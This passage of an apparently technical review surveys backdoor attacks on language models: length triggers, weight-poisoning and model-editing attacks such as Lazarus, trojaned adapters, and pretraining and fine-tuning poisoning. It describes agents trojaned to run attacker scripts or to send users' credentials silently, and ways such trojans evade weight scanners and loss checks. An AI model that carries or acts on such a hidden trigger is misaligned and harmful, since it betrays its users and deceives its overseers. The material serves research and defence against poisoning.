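Wen and colleagues gave a coding model the trojan that reveals the system prompt, then fine-tuned the model on clean data for news classification. The trojan's success rate fell to about 40%, while the model classified news almost as well as one that had started clean (91.55% against 91.68%). Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose therefore does not reliably remove a trojan of this kind.

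Defences that look for suspicious text also have little to find. One such defence deletes words that make a text less predictable. The attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time against the defence's most aggressive setting, and most of the small decrease probably came from making some inputs too short to set off the trojan. A defender who knows about length triggers could easily test for them by giving the model similar inputs of different lengths.

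### What a length trigger means for the theories

Theories based on small changes to an input, such as local linearity and concentration, do not apply directly to a length trigger. If an article is already long enough, the attacker doesn't have to change any of its tokens, and there may be no clean version of the article close to it.

The theory of non-robust features applies a little better, because length predicts the attacker's label in the poisoned data, which makes it a useful feature. But limiting the permitted changes to small edits or a few inserted words excludes most changes in length, so adversarial training with the same limits would probably miss the trigger.

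Ideas about smoothness still apply inside the model. Wen and colleagues found that input lengths close to the trigger partly activated the trojan. When the trigger was a length of at least 64 tokens, the model revealed its system prompt in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, and the rate reached 100% only at 67. They attribute this to the model representing neighbouring positions with similar vectors. This fits the limit that the law of robustness places on smooth models.

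The training data also affected how exact the trigger was. When Wen and colleagues included more normal examples close to the length limit, the boundary became sharper, but the attack became less reliable. They saw a similar effect with a trigger that combined a minimum length and a rare string. With ordinary sampling, the model relied mainly on the string and sometimes produced the payload in texts that were too short. It learned to require both conditions only after they added more examples in which one was missing.

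Length triggers can also help test whether the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant only when the trigger is rare. Clean data contain many long texts, so some clean examples will contradict the trojan. Wen and colleagues deliberately added such examples. Increasing their number from 20 to 100 reduced the success rate of an exact-length trigger from 96.88% to 78.12%, but that of a minimum-length trigger only from 97.96% to 94.90%. These results support the idea that clean data can weaken a naturally occurring trigger, but Wen and colleagues did not test how many more poisoned samples the attacker would need to compensate.

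## Experiments that plant triggers by editing weights

An attacker who can edit a finished model's weights can plant a trojan directly, whereas one who poisons training data relies on the model learning the trojan during the victim's training run. The attacker might upload an altered copy of a popular model, break into the storage where a company keeps its models, or work for the developer. The victim's training data can be clean, so filtering it will not reveal the attack.

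### Poisoned weights and model editing

Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) that a trojan in a pretrained model can survive the victim's fine-tuning. They trained the model on poisoned samples while discouraging changes that later clean training would undo. They also edited some weights directly, replacing the vectors of a few rare trigger words with the average vector of words typical of the target class. After fine-tuning on clean film reviews, the model misclassified nearly every negative review that contained a trigger.

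Later attacks borrowed from model editing, a family of methods for changing a single fact in a model without retraining it. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $k$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the editor wants this input to produce $v$ instead of $Wk$. The simplest solution is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, while any input perpendicular to $k$ produces the same output as before. An input that partly overlaps with $k$ receives part of the change. If the vectors for "winter garden" and "summer garden" had the same length and were 60 degrees apart, an edit aimed at the first phrase would have half its effect on the second. The linear theory of adversarial inputs predicts this kind of loose trigger, although a partial change may have no effect on later layers. Published editing methods also take typical inputs into account so that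 the edit changes their outputs less.

*BadEdit* (2024) used this approach to plant trojans with only 15 examples, and its attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe later versions that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They note that such edits lose exact control over the wording as the payload gets longer. They also describe a public demonstration from 2023, in which the company Mithril Security edited a 6-billion-parameter model to give one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks.

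### Trojaned adapters

Adapters are a more convenient target for attackers because people already expect to download them from strangers. In *The Philosopher's Stone* (2025), Dong, Xue and colleagues built trojaned LoRA adapters for models with 6 billion to 33 billion parameters, assuming an attacker with only consumer graphics cards. The attacker still trains on poisoned samples, but the victim never sees them.

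One of the two methods uses another language model to rewrite the poisoned samples so that they read naturally. A medical adapter trained with 100 such samples, 1% of its training data, recommended the attacker's drug in more than 92.5% of its answers to triggered prompts.

The other method starts with a harmless adapter that somebody else has made. The attacker trains a second adapter to link the trigger and payload so strongly that it may produce the payload even without the trigger, then adds the two sets of weight changes together:

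$$\Delta W = \Delta W_{\text{harmless}} + \Delta W_{\text{trojan}}.$$

Adding the harmless adapter dilutes the unwanted effect on ordinary inputs. On a 13-billion-parameter model with 5% poisoned data, this raised the attack success rate from about 50% with ordinary training to nearly 100%. A trojan can simply be an extra term in a sum, which suggests that it interferes little with the model's other skills.

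Dong and colleagues also tested the method on an agent that could run commands on a computer. The trigger was a request to install a particular program, and the payload was to download and run the attacker's script, which they replaced with a harmless one for the test. Across 100 paraphrases of the request, the best adapter made the agent run the script 86% of the time, compared with 64% for the best adapter from ordinary training. It never produced the payload for 100 unrelated commands. But with less poisoned training data, the same method succeeded only 23% to 28% of the time, and it failed when the agent used an email tool instead.

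The poisoned samples all used the same wording, yet the trojan responded to paraphrases. Dong and colleagues had included no normal examples of tool use in the training data, so nothing taught the adapter to distinguish this request from similar ones. This fits the prediction that a trigger is only as exact as it needs to be to fit the training data. Dong and colleagues did not measure near-trigger accuracy, so it is unknown whether a request to install some other program would also have set off the payload.

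### Lazarus

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) announced Lazarus, an attack that changes far less of the model. It repurposes about ten neurons or fewer to recognise a condition and force an output. Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea autonomously in February 2026, and Zeng and colleagues then spent several months testing it.

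In the relevant layers of a language model, each neuron has some weights that determine which inputs activate it and others that determine what it adds to the model's internal state. Zeng and colleagues looked for dormant neurons in the last of these layers, which has more than 12,000 neurons in the smallest model they tested. A neuron is dormant if silencing it barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. This definition doesn't depend on how often the neuron activates, although press reports describe dormant neurons as rarely active.

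Each repurposed neuron pushes the model towards one token of the payload, so a longer payload generally needs more neurons. A short command can still do a lot of damage by fetching a longer program from elsewhere. The agent's permissions therefore limit the attacker more than the number of neurons does.

Zeng and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such an edit can force the payload while barely affecting ordinary predictions. Let $\kappa$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's next-token predictions before and after someone silences the chosen neurons. The edit can then keep the average change in ordinary predictions to at most

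$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the attacker likes. The change is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of next tokens. In two of the three models, silencing 128 neurons kept $\kappa$ below 0.001, which gives a limit of about 2.2 percentage points.

The guarantee covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker has checked. It also requires that a linear rule can separate the model's internal representations of triggered and ordinary inputs. To see whether this was plausible, Zeng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the input to the last layer. The classifiers identified triggered contexts with over 96% accuracy in all three models. The proof assumes perfect separation, but this accuracy was enough for the attack to work in practice.

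In the main experiments, the payload was a harmless test command. The trigger was either a phrase in the user's request or an ordinary word that came up while the agent was working. The results for the second kind of trigger show how much the attack depended on the model:

| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used to fit the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
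| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The trojan in the Qwen model depended partly on the conditions under which the researchers fitted it. It succeeded 98.2% of the time on validation examples drawn from the same pool as the fitting data, but 83.7% of the time on a broader test set that included new tasks and an unfamiliar agent program.

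Most of these measurements use recorded agent sessions, in which the researchers supplied the earlier payload tokens and checked whether the model predicted the next one. The payload never appeared in recorded sessions that lacked a trigger. When the edited Nemotron model wrote its own responses, the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time, but for one trigger the payload also appeared in roughly 3 of 2,169 sessions where it should not have. Zeng and colleagues say more tests are needed in which triggered models act freely. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes one such demonstration, with ten edited neurons. The agent repaired a server normally for three turns, then tried to download and run an outside program when an error message appeared.

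The edits had little effect on normal performance. Of 88 terminal tasks, the original Qwen model completed 41 and two edited versions completed 37 each. The models had one attempt at each task, so a difference of four could easily be chance. Scores on two mathematics competitions fell by 0 to about 4 percentage points when the models had one attempt at each problem.

Getting one edit to work with several agent programs was harder, because each program requires its own command format. Zeng and colleagues edited 60 neurons in the Qwen model. The attack succeeded 75% and 26% of the time with two programs whose formats were in the fitting data, and 40% of the time with one whose format was not. In the 26% case, 88 of the 96 failed outputs contained the right command but had an error in the formatting around it. A trojan that has to produce exact text can therefore fail even when the trigger works.

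### Comparing a model with its original

A Lazarus edit shows most clearly when the model's weights are compared with the originals. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires this comparison, so users need to know where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights, while ordinary fine-tuning tends to change weights throughout a model.

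Zeng and colleagues recommend the comparison but don't measure how well it works. If a downloaded model is supposed to be an exact copy, the test is simple because any difference is suspicious. If someone has fine-tuned it, the defender has to separate malicious changes from legitimate ones. A trojaned adapter is even harder to judge this way, because the base model is unchanged and the adapter is supposed to be new. The comparison also fails if an insider tampered with the model before its developer stored the reference copy.

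Defenders can sometimes detect edits without the original model. A detector using only weight statistics caught 32 of 35 edited models and falsely flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the company Exabeam, objects that catching experimental edits doesn't prove a scanner would catch an attack designed to evade it. He seems right, since all the edited models were variants of the same attack on the same three base models.

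### Unused capacity and what training finds

The theory of non-robust features traces vulnerability to patterns that predict the label in the training data. It doesn't explain the origin of the trojan in Lazarus, which works even though these models' original training data probably didn't link the trigger to the payload.

Manoj and Blum's idea of spare capacity explains it better, and dormant neurons are one place to find such capacity. But Zeng and colleagues checked for dormancy using agent tasks, mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge questions. A neuron that seems useless on all of these might not be spare, because it might still matter for something rarer, such as a little-used language.

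The trojan still depends on data in two ways. First, the model learned to represent the trigger during its original training, which is why a linear classifier could recognise it. The edit adds a new response to that existing representation. Second, the researchers fitted the edit using examples of triggered and ordinary contexts, though 23 examples were sometimes enough. In most settings, they could get high success rates by calculating the weights without any gradient training, but the resulting trojan was not always well hidden. For one Nemotron trigger, the calculated weights shifted ordinary predictions by an average divergence of 2.8, compared with 0.002 after further training of the same neurons.

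Lazarus also shows how a trigger can be more exact than a purely linear edit allows. Each neuron has a gate that lets strongly positive scores through but reduces strongly negative ones almost to zero, so a partial match to the trigger doesn't have to produce a partial payload. The gate does the same job as the threshold in the superposition theory. But Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test phrases that resembled the trigger, so it is uncertain how exact their trojans are.

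These experiments show that a network can contain this kind of trojan, but not that training on poisoned data tends to produce one. Ordinary training can change every weight, so it might spread a trojan across many neurons and never use the dormant ones. Zeng and colleagues found that gradient training could create the trojan without a calculated starting point, with success rates of 78% to 98% on new tasks. But they had already chosen the neurons and allowed only those to change.

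With the same 5% of poisoned data, Dong and colleagues' adapters produced the payload about half the time after ordinary training and almost always when made with the additive method. The additive method's combined adapter had up to twice the rank of an ordinary one, but the part containing the trojan was no larger than an ordinary adapter. The ordinary adapter therefore probably had enough room for a reliable trojan, but its training didn't produce one. Weight edits cannot show how many poisoned samples a normal training run would need to produce one, or how that number changes as models and datasets grow.

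## Experiments that vary model size and the amount of poisoned data

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each were enough to plant a simple trojan, and that models of very different sizes needed about the same number. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so larger models would be much harder to attack if attackers had to poison a fixed fraction of it. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and poisoning 0.1% of them, the fraction Zhang and colleagues poisoned in their smaller dataset, would take about 155,000 documents of the same length. Later experiments suggest that the number of documents needed depends heavily on what the trojan has to do and how much further training it has to survive.

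### Gibberish from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

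Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. A perplexity of 20 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones, so gibberish scores very high.

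With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, above the 50 that counted as success. At about 1,680 tokens each, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The poisoned fraction was about 22 times smaller for the largest model, but the trojan was no weaker. In charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, the final increase with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the others. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

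This comparison changes both model size and the amount of clean data. Extra clean data might dilute the poison, but larger models learn more from each example, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text help separate them. In the 600-million-parameter models, the trojan appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, with no clear effect from a fourfold variation in clean text. In the 2-billion-parameter models, it took about 100 to 200, again with no clear effect of clean data. The two largest models began to respond after about 100 to 125, so size may have helped the attacker slightly. However, a fourfold range is narrow, and the researchers did not run this test on the larger models.

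Another experiment covered a wider range of poison fractions by resuming the training of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published copies from many stages of its training. The backdoor was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Across poison fractions from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

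The number of poisoned samples needed depended partly on how they were arranged. Models needed more when each batch, the group of samples behind one update of the weights, contained many poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. In another test, they trained Pythia on batches of only poisoned samples, starting from points at which it had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. Each time, the trojan became reliable after about four poisoned batches, or about 4,100 samples. Concentrating the poisoned samples was therefore very inefficient, but the amount of earlier clean training made no clear difference, even though it varied fourfold.

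### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned chat models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse an equal number that didn't. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned samples needed. One model, trained on 100 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered requests, with a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%.

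They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch from English to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to exceed 80% success. For a dataset of $n$ examples with $\beta$ poisoned samples, they fitted the formula

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^{\beta}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $b$ is about 0.9. Solving for the poison count gives

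$$\beta = \frac{\ln\ln(n/2) - \ln\ln(1/\text{ASR})}{\ln(1/b)}.$$

Because the double logarithm grows so slowly, the attacker needs only about 17% more poisoned samples to keep the success rate at 80% when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so although this one summarizes the results well, it is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

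The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more. With 1,000 examples, reducing it by a factor of 16 increased the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number needed therefore depends on how the developer trains the model as well as on the model itself.

### Why clean data might not dilute a trojan

A very simple picture of training can explain these results. Suppose that a single weight $w$ controls the response to the trigger. It starts at 0, and the payload appears reliably once it is close to 1. Each poisoned sample closes a share $\eta$ of the remaining gap. Clean text never contains the trigger, so it doesn't change $w$. After $m$ poisoned samples,

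$$w = 1-(1-\eta)^m.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.01, the weight reaches 0.63 after 100 samples and 0.92 after 250. The formula depends on the learning rate, through $\eta$, but not on the amount of clean data.

Now suppose that clean training slowly erases the trojan, because of a penalty on large weights or because ordinary text uses some of the same neurons. If each clean step removes a share $\delta$ of $w$, and a share $q$ of all steps contains poison, $w$ eventually settles near

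$$\frac{q\eta}{q\eta+\delta}.$$

The result now depends on the poison fraction $q$. Which formula applies depends on how quickly the model forgets relative to the length of training. If each clean step removes a fraction $\delta$ of one millionth of the trojan, 100,000 clean steps remove less than 10% of it, so the number of poisoned samples determines the result. Over 100 million steps, the early samples would have almost no remaining effect, and the attacker would have to keep adding poison at a steady rate.

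### How quickly clean training removes a trojan

The attack success rate fell slowly when Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is slower than the steady erasure in the simple picture. Models that had all reached nearly 100% success lost the trojan at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data. Clean training also made the trigger more exact. Near-trigger accuracy, which had dropped somewhat after concentrated poisoning, quickly recovered.

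Forgetting was more complete in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned samples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to almost zero, however many poisoned samples the Llama model had seen. When the poisoned samples came at the end, the attack needed more of them to succeed if the model had first trained on more clean examples. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this. The result shows that the amount of clean data can affect how many poisoned samples an attack needs, even though it had little effect when they spread the poisoned samples evenly through training.

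Training that directly contradicts the payload weakens the trojan much faster. The payload here is a switch to German, so the researchers taught the poisoned GPT-3.5 models to answer German questions in English, which is roughly equivalent to safety training. Between 50 and 100 examples were enough to weaken the trojan substantially. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the trojan's success rate close to zero.

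The 72 models that learned to produce gibberish had no training after pretraining. The 250-document finding therefore does not show whether a trojan planted during pretraining would survive the further training used to make a finished product. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex payloads.

### Poisoning a model that becomes an agent

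*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a harder attack. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, and the trojan had to survive all the training needed to turn a base model into an agent. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put each model through clean instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

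The experiments compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee of that company might type without any help from the attacker.

The main measure of success was generous to the attacker. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the payload appeared at least once. If a single attempt works with probability $p$, at least one of 32 works with probability

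$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

A trojan that works on 5% of attempts would score 81%. The researchers justify the measure by pointing out that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But it makes the trojan look more reliable than it is on any one occasion, so the single-attempt rates are useful too:

| Parameters | File path, one attempt | File path, any of 32 | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, any of 32 |
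|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

These figures are averages over three random seeds, and results varied widely between seeds. With the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter models scored between 24.4% and 83.5% on the 32-attempt measure, and the smallest models scored between 0.5% and 30.6%. Success was also concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 10.9% chance of success per attempt, about 97% of prompts in the middle row would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, instead of 51.9%.

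Even with this much noise, the increase with model size is large, especially for the file-path trigger. The comparison shows that a larger model trained on the same data is more likely to keep the trojan through later training. It doesn't test whether the number or the fraction of poisoned examples matters, because both were the same for every model.

The form of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the model's size. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, and others were prose, such as forum answers or technical notes, that described the command as the correct response. With the file-path trigger, the prose documents produced the 92.7% success rate in the largest model, while the sample conversations produced 3.2%. The researchers suggest that the model learns the prose descriptions as fact, which later training is unlikely to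 correct, whereas new conversations can overwrite a habit learned from old ones.

### What happens with less poison

The attack nearly collapsed at lower poison fractions. The researchers tried smaller numbers of prose documents and gave each model an amount of clean text suited to its size. They could afford only one run in each case. The results for the rare string, again counting any success in 32 attempts, were:

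| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison fraction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
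| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents produced no successes at any of the three sizes, and 2,500 produced none in the two smaller models.

So 250 documents are not enough for some trojans. The comparison with Souly and colleagues is slightly unfair, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, while theirs averaged 1,680. Their 250 documents contain as many tokens as about 2,100 of the shorter ones, but even 2,500 of the shorter ones had almost no effect on the finished agents. The number of documents is also a crude measure of the amount of poison, since, as Anthropic notes, an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the data can make that page longer.

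A weaker version of the constant-count claim is that, for any particular trojan, the number of poisoned samples needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. The three runs with 50,000 documents are the best test of this in the table, and they don't support it. The success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. It should have been similar at all three sizes if only the count mattered, or risen with size if larger models also learn more easily.

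Model size and poison fraction may both have affected the results. The smallest model may have been too weak to keep the trojan, while the largest was trained on poison diluted in more clean text. Chance could also explain the pattern. In the main experiment, three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on about 500,000 poisoned documents scored between 0.3% and 9.4% with the same trigger. The single model trained on a tenth as many poisoned documents scored higher than all three, though it was also trained on less clean text (40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion), which might have helped. Telling these explanations apart would require several more seeds at each size.

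The finding of Souly and colleagues therefore still holds for simple payloads measured soon after planting. It is not known whether the number of samples needed is also constant for a trojan that has to survive a full training pipeline. If it is, the number is probably far above 250.

### Clean examples teach the model when to stay quiet

In a fine-tuning experiment on agents, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a higher minimum number of poisoned samples than Souly and colleagues had. For their paper, *SilentCall*, they trained an agent to send the user's credentials to an attacker when the date it received was in a certain year. The agent also completed the user's request and mentioned only that in its reply. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned samples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

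No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Success was common from about 1,000 poisoned samples. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data.

Their results support a minimum count but don't rule out an effect of the fraction. None of the 18 runs with less than 15% poison succeeded, compared with 21 of the 24 with more than 55%. The share of runs that succeeded fell only once as the fraction increased, from 22 of 48 to 6 of 17. Runs with a higher fraction also tended to have a higher count, and the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the two effects are hard to separate. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean samples differed only in their random seed, yet the trojan's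 success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which runs had learned the trojan.

The choice of trigger may explain why this attack needed so many samples. Every training conversation stated a year, and the clean ones used earlier years. Each clean example therefore contained something very similar to the trigger and trained the model to behave normally, whereas in the simple picture of training, clean text does not change the trigger's weight. The trigger is probably not the only reason, because the payload was more complex than switching languages and Pallakonda and colleagues used a stricter criterion for success.

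The amount of clean data had a much clearer effect on how exact the trigger was. When poisoned samples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful trojans produced the payload in at most 2% of conversations without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned samples were the majority. With just 795 clean samples, the typical successful trojan sent the credentials in 94% of untriggered conversations, which a developer would notice almost immediately. These results are good evidence for the prediction that a trigger becomes only as exact as the training data require. Adding clean data can therefore help the attacker, because it trains the model to withhold the payload when the trigger is absent.

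### Harm to ordinary performance

An attacker also wants to avoid making the model noticeably worse at everything else. To measure this harm, Halder and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on different fractions of poisoned conversations, in which a rare trigger preceded either gibberish or French. They then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model, and found that the relative increase roughly followed a power law:

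$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poison fraction and $C$ and $a$ are fitted numbers.

A standard argument predicts that $a$ should be 2. If the loss is smooth, a small amount of poisoned data moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, so a small change in the weights raises the loss in proportion to the square of that change. Doubling the amount of poisoned data should therefore quadruple the increase in loss. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, so at least one of these assumptions must fail for real training runs.

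Halder and colleagues propose that rare examples are responsible. In their simplified model, each training example concerns one of many separate facts, and some examples have extreme values that carry much of the information. The learner clips these values to limit the damage from poison, but clipping also loses information. One poisoned example can determine what the learner learns about a fact with only a few clean examples, but it is outweighed when there are many. For one choice of how common the extreme values are, the harm is proportional to $\epsilon^{0.5}$ when each fact has few clean examples and to $\epsilon$ when each has many, where $\epsilon$ is the poison fraction. Cutting the poison fraction by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the harm by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. The link to language models is more speculative because it rests on several assumptions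 about how they train.

By the end of training, both $C$ and $a$ were higher in larger models. At small poison fractions, a higher $C$ increases the damage and a higher $a$ reduces it. Suppose that $C = 1$ and $a = 1$ for a small model, and $C = 3$ and $a = 1.3$ for a large one. With 10% poison, perplexity rises by 10% in the small model and 15% in the large one. With 0.01% poison, it rises by 0.01% in the small model and about 0.002% in the large one. Heavy poisoning could therefore do more damage to a larger model, while the light poisoning that a realistic attacker can manage could do less.

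If the harm to general performance depends on the fraction of data that is poisoned, while the trojan's success depends mostly on the number of poisoned documents, a fixed set of poisoned documents will do less visible damage as datasets grow. Even with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* scored within one percentage point of clean models on general benchmarks.

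### Model size and adversarial prompts

Larger models seem easier to poison. Apart from the results on agents, Souly and colleagues cite *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, in which Bowen and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. *Sleeper Agents* also found that trojans were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks will get easier as models and datasets grow together, because the models become more susceptible and the extra clean data offers little protection. Their argument seems right for trojans that clean training barely affects, but the results on agents leave it uncertain for harder payloads.

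*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) found that, without adversarial training (training to resist attacks), larger language models were not reliably harder to fool with adversarial prompts. Larger models did benefit more from this training. Making a model larger therefore seems to increase its vulnerability to poisoning without consistently affecting its vulnerability to adversarial prompts. If a single underlying sensitivity caused both weaknesses, they would probably change with size in a similar way. This is only weak evidence against a shared cause, because the experiments used different models, tasks and measures of success.

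Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the trigger's usefulness as a feature fell by a factor of almost 5 between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, yet the trojan was just as strong. The definition averages over all the data, so rare features count as less useful. The trojan's strength seems to depend more on how well the trigger predicts the payload when the trigger is present, and that prediction was perfect for both models.

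Boundary tilting fits the gibberish results best, because it predicts that clean data without the trigger won't dilute the trojan. The theory gives less reason to expect the number of poisoned examples needed to stay constant in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, because every clean example contained something that resembled the trigger.

The direction of the trend also matches theories that larger models are easier to poison because they have more room for a trojan, but the extra room may not be the cause. Larger models learn more from each example of any kind, which could explain the same trend. The law of robustness is compatible with Howe and colleagues' finding, since it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will make a large model smooth.

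## Tests of adversarial training against planted triggers

If trojans and adversarial inputs were the same weakness, curing a model of one should also cure it of the other. The usual cure for adversarial inputs is adversarial training, which minimises the loss under the worst change that a search can find for each training input:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

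The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the search may make. Early tests on image classifiers gave opposite results, and differences in $\Delta$ seem to explain much of the disagreement.

### Image classifiers

Adversarial training succeeded most clearly in a small experiment in which Manoj and Blum tested their theorem on handwritten digits. Their trigger was a faint X in the top-left corner, which changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversarial search had the same limit, so it could in principle have produced the same X. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 100% after ordinary training and 0% after adversarial training. Even with 30% poisoned, the rate after adversarial training was only 5%.

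The adversarially trained networks' predictions differed from 7% of the training labels when 5% of the data was poisoned, 17% when 15% was poisoned and 33% when 30% was poisoned. Each error rate is two or three points above the poison fraction, so the networks had almost certainly classified most poisoned images as the digits they really showed. The training error on clean data was only 2%, so a developer who knew what to expect would have noticed the difference.

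Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the reverse. They added a small sticker to images that already belonged to the target class and left the labels correct. Adversarial training made the networks much more robust to adversarial inputs, but it also made the trojans work better:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on adversarial images | Attack success rate |
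|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The effect was even larger when CIFAR-10 contained a fifth as many poisoned images. The attack then succeeded 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training.

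Weng and colleagues explain this using Ilyas and colleagues' theory, in which the sticker counts as a robust feature and adversarial training makes the network rely on it more. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the search could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, far too little to add or remove a sticker.

Adversarial training also raised the success rate of a trigger that removed the blue from a small patch, from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10. Weng and colleagues call this trigger non-robust because people barely see it. But removing the blue can change a pixel's value by much more than 8 levels, so the trigger may be robust by the formal definition, which depends on what the search can change, not on what people notice.

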